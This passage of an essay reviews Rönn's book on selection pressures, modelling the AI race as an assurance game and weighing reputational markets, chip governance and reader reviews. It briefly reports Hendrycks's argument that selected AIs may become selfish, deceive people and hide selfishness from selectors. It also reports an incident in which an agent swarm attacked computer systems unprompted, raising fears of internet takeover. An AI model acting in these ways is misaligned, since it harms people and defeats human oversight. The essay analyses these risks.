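Rönn focuses mainly on selection among the companies and states that develop AI. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection will also act on the AI systems themselves. They vary, some succeed more than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, deceive people and seek power.

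In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many obedient dogs because people stopped aggressive ones from breeding. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and release, AI is domesticated in this sense, and a system that shows signs of selfishness should spread less.

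An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness Hendrycks set out to explain. That is a fair answer to an argument from natural selection, but an AI could acquire dangerous motives in other ways, and they don't claim to rule this out.

Their reply does little to weaken Rönn's argument. They point out that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could select AI systems for lethality just as some breeders select dogs for fighting. They write that with domesticated species "everything depends on the desires of the breeders", and Rönn is worried about the breeders.

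They come closer to answering him when they discuss markets. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode its safety, yet it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. But Boudry and Friederich give much of the credit to regulation and legal liability, the kind of measures Rönn wants for AI. Airline passengers also pay for their own safety, unlike the car buyers whom Bonnefon and colleagues asked about cars that would sacrifice them to save pedestrians. And AI may be harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it can fail in many more ways and its makers understand it less well.

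Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear that AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision. They pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. AI now does a growing part of the work of developing new models, although people still decide which ones to train and release. Boudry and Friederich expect that even an AI in charge of its own development would choose its successors with foresight, so selection would not be blind. But that foresight would do little to reassure people whose interests the AI doesn't share.

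### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If slowing down always leaves a developer worse off, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma like the original fishing game, in which each boat earns more by overfishing whatever the other does. A boat that overfishes alone earns 4. But a developer that races ahead with an unsafe system may be harmed by it too, so suppose the payoff for racing alone is only 2.5.

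| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **You race** | 2.5 | 2 |

Racing is still the best reply to a competitor who races, because it earns 2 instead of 1. But the best reply to a competitor who holds back is now to hold back too, which earns 3 instead of 2.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, because neither competitor gains by switching alone.

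If a share *x* of developers hold back, their average payoff is 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*, while the others average 2.5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 0.5*x*. Holding back has the higher payoff when 1.5*x* > 1, which means that more than two-thirds of developers hold back. The replicator equation is d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1.5*x* − 1). If 60% hold back at first, only 5% still do after about seven units of time. If 75% hold back at first, the share rises to 95% in about the same time.

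The equation describes large populations, but there are only a few leading developers. With six, holding back is the better choice only if at least four of the other five do the same. With two, each has to think the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

This result depends on the payoff of 2.5 for racing alone. If a successful lead is worth 4 and a disaster is worth 0, that payoff implies a 37.5% chance of disaster. Once developers put the chance below 25%, racing alone is worth more than 3 to them, and mutual restraint is no longer stable. A developer that trusts its own carefulness may well put it far lower, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma even if the estimate were wrong. Rönn told Clearer Thinking that everyone in the race thinks they are the good guys, and can therefore justify less testing as a way to help the good guys win.

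Mistakes about the other side can do similar damage. Rönn mentions the scientists at Los Alamos, who believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb when Germany was far from having one. In an assurance game, people who wrongly believe their opponent is racing will race too, so reliable evidence of restraint could change what they do even without fines.

### The race in 2026

Rönn's book predates the events of 2026, so he doesn't make the comparison with them himself. In his September essay, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He was alarmed partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. In the table's terms, he was arguing that an unsafe lead is worth less than developers assume. The agents also sacrificed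 themselves for the group, which suggests that AI doesn't have to be selfish in Hendrycks's sense to be dangerous.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. He wrote that limiting the pace of progress would need coordination, and that some forms of coordination faced legal obstacles and would require government support. This fits Rönn's account, in which a company can take precautions alone if they put it at little disadvantage, but needs others to join it when the disadvantage would be large. The evaluators could still matter a lot, because they would help each company find out whether its competitors were restraining themselves.

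Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leader's position, so we can't infer from Amodei's support for one whether restraint would benefit a company that was behind.

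On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) begins its summary of the terms with "press ahead". The signatories promised checks on their work, but the two-thirds threshold depends on how many companies actually hold back, so six signatures alone don't meet it.

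Anthropic then did slow down a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report, describes two measures from the end of November. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. So a company can sometimes slow down alone. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company adopted voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

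Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, whereas Rönn's argument about pressure from capital would lead us to expect a fall. But one morning's trading after a short delay is weak evidence, and investors might react differently if a longer delay let a competitor take the lead.

Amodei also claims that the competition for talent can reward caution. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Rönn would call this a Darwinian angel, and it works through the same need for staff that he blames for the race. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being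 ahead also speeds up the field.

A similar pressure is harder to see between states. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping China's Communist Party catch up. If a government regards falling behind as a disaster, holding back alone might be worth 0 to it instead of 1. It should then hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that the other side will do the same. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each government could use the hotline to learn about the other's accidents, but not how fast the other is developing AI.

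## Reputational markets, the conversation with Liv Boeree, and the reviews

Rönn wants to use both central power and reputation to make cooperation advantageous worldwide. The proposal he develops at length is the reputational market, which relies on companies refusing to do business with others that have a bad reputation.

### Force or reputation

Rönn's most hopeful example of central power is the European Union. He told The Jim Rutt Show that about 14% of the world's countries have voluntarily given up some sovereignty to it in exchange for access to a single market. The United Nations offers no comparable reward and can't enforce its decisions against powerful members. The International Criminal Court, a separate body, has the same enforcement problem, and Vladimir Putin has visited countries that had promised to arrest him.

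Rönn also worries about a world government that could enforce its decisions. Bostrom imagined one that makes everybody wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can step in when someone seems to be preparing a catastrophe. Bostrom meant this High-Tech Panopticon to provoke debate about freedom and safety and, as Rönn notes, wasn't recommending it. Rönn bases his own objection on Goodhart's law again, since a government judged only on preventing catastrophes would have no reason to protect anything else. He would accept more central control over nuclear weapons and pollution if citizens could vote on how the central body used it.

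Rutt proposed that states let anyone inspect and photograph any site that isn't private, and that they cut off all trade with any state that refuses. Rönn liked this but expected states to become more secretive over time unless some central power stopped them. Rönn's own scheme has a similar weakness, because companies that refuse to trade with a defector lose business.

### From bets to a score

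The scheme relies on producers depending on one another. Rönn illustrates this with a man who made a chicken sandwich from scratch, which took six months and cost $1,500. Advanced AI needs chips that only a few companies design. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon. Rönn calls each of these suppliers a governance node, because a project collapses if the supplier pulls out.

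Suppliers would still have to know whom to refuse, and the market is meant to tell them. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. Rönn adapts this from "futarchy", the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on what they value and bet on how to achieve it. His version has five steps:

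1. Participants fill in a survey about what they value for its own sake, and propose ways to measure it.
2. They bet on how an organisation will affect those measures.
3. The market multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get a forecast.
4. It multiplies each forecast by the weight that participants give to the value concerned, and adds these up into a score.
5. Any organisation that does business with a low scorer loses some of its own score.

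Rönn gives the example of an imaginary company called BigOil. Bettors see a 5% chance that it will emit more than 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and their overall forecast is 0.3 million tonnes. The unlikely outcome contributes at least 0.05 × 5 million = 0.25 million tonnes of that forecast. This suits Rönn's purpose, because a small chance of a huge harm should count for a lot. But it also makes the score very sensitive to small errors about rare events. If bettors raised the chance to 10%, the forecast would nearly double.

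Rönn adds a forecast of 1,053 lost years of healthy life. With a weight of 5% for each million tonnes of carbon and 10% for each thousand healthy years, the score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203. The arithmetic is right, but both terms measure harm, so a higher score is worse. Everywhere else he treats a low score as bad, so the market would have to reverse the sign.

The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes the units. The table shows what happens if the market keeps the same weights but counts carbon in thousands of tonnes:

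| | Carbon in millions of tonnes | Carbon in thousands of tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| **Carbon** | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 300 × 0.05 = 15 |
| **Healthy life** | 0.1053 | 0.1053 |
| **Total** | 0.1203 | 15.1053 |
| **Carbon's share of the total** | 12% | 99% |

In Rönn's units, 2,000 tonnes of carbon count as much as one year of healthy life. Setting that exchange rate is the real ethical judgement, and people who tell a survey that nature deserves 5% and health 10% haven't made it. Rönn told Rutt about a better method from health economics, in which researchers ask people how many years of full health they would give up to cure a condition such as blindness.

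Rönn writes that the surveys could express humanity's collective values, but they would cover only people who joined the market, who might not share his priorities. He cites Greenberg's survey of more than 2,100 people, in which 37% rated personal agency as very important and only 19% gave high importance to reducing global suffering.

### Who has to care first

Rönn illustrates the sanctions with another imaginary company, Irresponsible AI Inc., which the market rates as likely to enable a terrorist attack within a year. TSMC stops selling it chips because TSMC fears that its own score would otherwise fall and ASML would stop supplying it. ASML would cut off TSMC for fear of losing investment from pension funds.

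Suppose TSMC earns 10 from the AI company and would lose 200 without ASML's machines. It should drop the AI company if it sees more than a 5% chance that ASML will cut it off. But if ASML carries out the threat, it loses TSMC's orders. If those orders are worth 50, ASML will act only if the pension funds can cost it more than that. If TSMC doubts that they can, it has little to fear. Rönn compares the chain to nesting dolls. Each company cares only if the next one does, so somebody at the centre has to care without being pressured.

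He chooses pension funds because they manage $51 trillion in OECD countries, which he thinks is about half the world's total, and because they should want their members to have a world to retire in. Their influence over ASML looks weak, though. When a fund sells its ASML shares, another investor buys them, and ASML receives no less money unless it needs to issue new ones. Funds might have more influence if they kept their shares and voted them.

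Rönn doesn't say how much of a bad score should pass to a trading partner. If each link passes on a tenth, TSMC takes on 10% of the AI company's penalty, ASML takes on 1% and the funds 0.1%, which they would hardly notice. If each link passes on nearly everything, even companies only remotely connected to the culprit get bad scores. The scheme is also less decentralised than Rönn suggests. Anyone could bet, but enforcement would fall to a few chip companies and fund managers whom the public didn't elect.

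Rönn's evidence that companies can pass pressure along a supply chain comes from carbon accounting, where a company that promises net zero has to count its suppliers' emissions. Since late 2023, Normative's clients had invited an average of 19 suppliers each to its platform. But a client loses very little by inviting a supplier to manage its emissions, whereas TSMC would have to give up a paying customer.

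### The comparison with ESG ratings

Pension funds have already helped spread one kind of score, the ESG ratings that grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Rönn treats these ratings as a warning because companies can improve them by publishing promises and long reports, and because different raters' scores have an average correlation of only 54%.

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54, so Rönn's figure is correct. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The figure is therefore not the share of companies that raters agree about, and at that level a company in one rater's top tenth can be below average for another. The lowest correlation they found between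 two raters was 0.38, well above Rönn's low extreme of 13.9%. They put the correlation between credit ratings at 99%, while Rönn gives 94% to 96%.

Rönn blames the disagreement between raters on arbitrary weights, and writes that Sustainalytics gives greenhouse gases 24 times the weight that Refinitiv does. But Berg and colleagues attribute only 6% of the disagreement to weights. They attribute 38% to raters covering different topics and 56% to raters measuring the same topic differently. For example, one rater may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.

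This supports Rönn's proposal better than his own explanation does. The measure for a bet has to be set in advance, so people who disagree about the price are forecasting the same thing. The study also found that raters who score a company highly on one topic tend to score it highly on others. Bettors who let one good impression influence their other forecasts would tend to lose money.

Competing markets might still choose different measures. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because a standard would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. The same argument favours several reputational markets, as Rönn and Rutt both wanted, even though some of the disagreement would return.

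### Jim Rutt's objections

Rutt, who has followed prediction markets for two decades, thought reputational markets were probably the book's biggest contribution, but doubted that many of the bets could be settled. He asked how anyone could prove that OpenAI's software had led to a terrorist attack if the attackers had also used a competitor's. Rönn answered that police might find the chat logs on a seized computer, and that rules for assigning responsibility would have to develop with practice. Chat logs could show that the attackers had used the software, but not whether they would have failed without it.

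Other bets would depend on facts a company keeps secret. Rönn would let bettors vote on which information would most change their forecasts. Publishing it would temporarily raise the company's score, while refusing would lower the score more and more as the settlement date approached. Rutt suggested a second bet on whether the company would publish, with refunds on the main bet if it didn't. Refunds would protect the bettors, but Rönn's penalty would give the company a more direct reason to publish.

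Rönn had a weaker answer about the weights. He had suggested that competing markets might converge on similar scores, as bookmakers converge on similar odds. Rutt replied that bookmakers do so because of arbitrage. If one bookmaker charges 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a team wins, and another charges 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, anyone can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1. Such trades push the odds together. Nobody can profit by trading on the difference between a market that weights carbon at 5% and one that weights it at 20%, because the weights aren't predictions of events. Rönn accepted this and said that people would have to trust the wisdom of the crowd to some degree.

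Rönn may not need the weights to converge. A pension fund could take its forecasts from the market and apply its own weights. Different funds would then punish different companies, but they could still act together against a company that looked bad under almost any weights.

Bets on catastrophes have problems that Rutt didn't raise. Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of human extinction, so traders have no financial reason to make one. Also, if traders predict an attack and TSMC therefore stops supplying the company, the attack may never happen, and those traders would lose their money. The market could refund such bets whenever suppliers acted, much as Hanson's futarchy refunds bets about policies that nobody adopts.

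### Chip suppliers in 2026

The United States has already used chips as a governance node by restricting exports of the most advanced ones to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that large-scale smuggling undermines these controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia's H100 chips.

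China is also building alternatives. Rönn told Clearer Thinking in 2025 that the restrictions had led it to race to build its own chip supply chain. In December 2026, TechNode reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already using Huawei's chips to answer a substantial share of users' requests to one of its models. Training a frontier model is a different job, so this doesn't mean that China can do without foreign chips. But Rönn had hoped that mutual dependence would eventually push China and the United States to negotiate, and China has less reason to do so as it becomes more self-sufficient. TSMC and ASML could probably still stop an American developer, but their power over Chinese developers is shrinking.

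Rönn now works on part of this problem. By September 2025 he was co-founder and chief executive of Lucid Computing, which develops technology to track the location of export-controlled chips. He told Clearer Thinking that chips could in theory refuse to train a model without evidence that it was safe, but that this wasn't realistic yet, so the company was concentrating on location. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that the firm has 15 people and closed a $13 million funding round in November 2026.

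Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a broader trial, which aims to verify where chips are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded, without revealing the model. The trial starts with 16 H100 chips. A government-funded institute will try to defeat the checks, and the results will be public even if the institute succeeds. The company concedes that nobody has worked out how to scale this up to 100,000 chips, and that it can't verify what happens on undeclared computers.

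Nvidia has also developed location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers would have good reason not to. Checks like these could one day supply the evidence that a reputational market needs to settle its bets. For now their main use is to help states enforce export controls, so Rönn's current work depends more on central enforcement than his book's main proposal does. He sees export controls as a first step that would get the technology built before countries are ready for a wider agreement.

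### The conversation with Liv Boeree

Boeree interviewed Rönn in 2024 at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, for *Escaping The Moloch Trap*, episode 31 of her Win-Win Podcast. According to the timed chapters in the show notes, nearly 13 minutes of the roughly hour-long conversation are about markets, betting on values and the problems that reputational markets solve. Another seven cover central mechanisms and the risks of over-centralisation, followed by about three minutes each on "The Burning Man Model" and "Mixed Economies".

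According to the notes, Rönn and Boeree looked together for solutions to short-term thinking and to the way markets let companies pass their costs to others. The notes don't record who raised which objection, or what the two thought of Burning Man, where visitors give things away instead of selling them. Rönn told Rutt that he had also mentioned his new preference for the word "Moloch" on Boeree's podcast.

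Boeree was a sympathetic interviewer. Rönn calls her a friend, and the publisher quotes her recommending his book to "anyone on planet Earth".

### Endorsements and reviews

The other endorsers include the physicist Max Tegmark, the philosopher William MacAskill and Chris Anderson, the head of TED. Publishers collect such praise to sell books, so it is poor evidence of what independent readers think. Newspapers and trade magazines seem to have given the book little attention, and most of the independent reaction comes from ordinary readers.

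On Goodreads, 75 people had given Rönn's book an average of 3.7 stars out of 5. Admirers found it easy to read, and one compared it to putting on new glasses. Several liked its account of the problem but not its solutions. One loved much of the book but didn't believe in the solutions, though they admitted they had no better ones. A Slovak reader called the second part idealistic to the point of being infantile. Another thought the solutions insufficient as they stood but useful for starting a discussion, which is closer to Rönn's own view that reputational markets are not "a silver bullet".

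One reader doubted the premise because Indigenous groups have often planned for the long term. This reader suspected that capitalism and colonialism explain short-sightedness better than evolution does. That is a good objection to the publisher's claim that humans are wired for short-term success. It is weaker against Rönn's account of selection pressures, which predicts that people will behave differently where different behaviour is rewarded. The most cynical reviewer thought the book was part of a marketing campaign for its author's certification software. Rönn did run Normative when the book came out, and he uses its platform as evidence for his proposal.

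The complaint about gloom comes mainly from one review, which appears almost word for word under two accounts. Its writer enjoyed the first half but found the book too depressing to finish after Donald Trump's re-election. Three-quarters of the way through, she skipped to the last chapter and was disappointed that its conclusion was to vote and shop conscientiously. She may have missed some of Rönn's larger proposals by skipping.

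Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that the last chapter is about what individuals can do. He wants them to recognise harmful incentives before they blame anyone, and then to look for such incentives where they have some influence, such as in a workplace that promotes the wrong people. He recommends voting and careful spending, but concedes that one person's purchases make only a tiny difference. He also suggests that readers think about where they put their pensions. This advice is the closest to his own scheme, because he needs pension funds to be the first investors to care.
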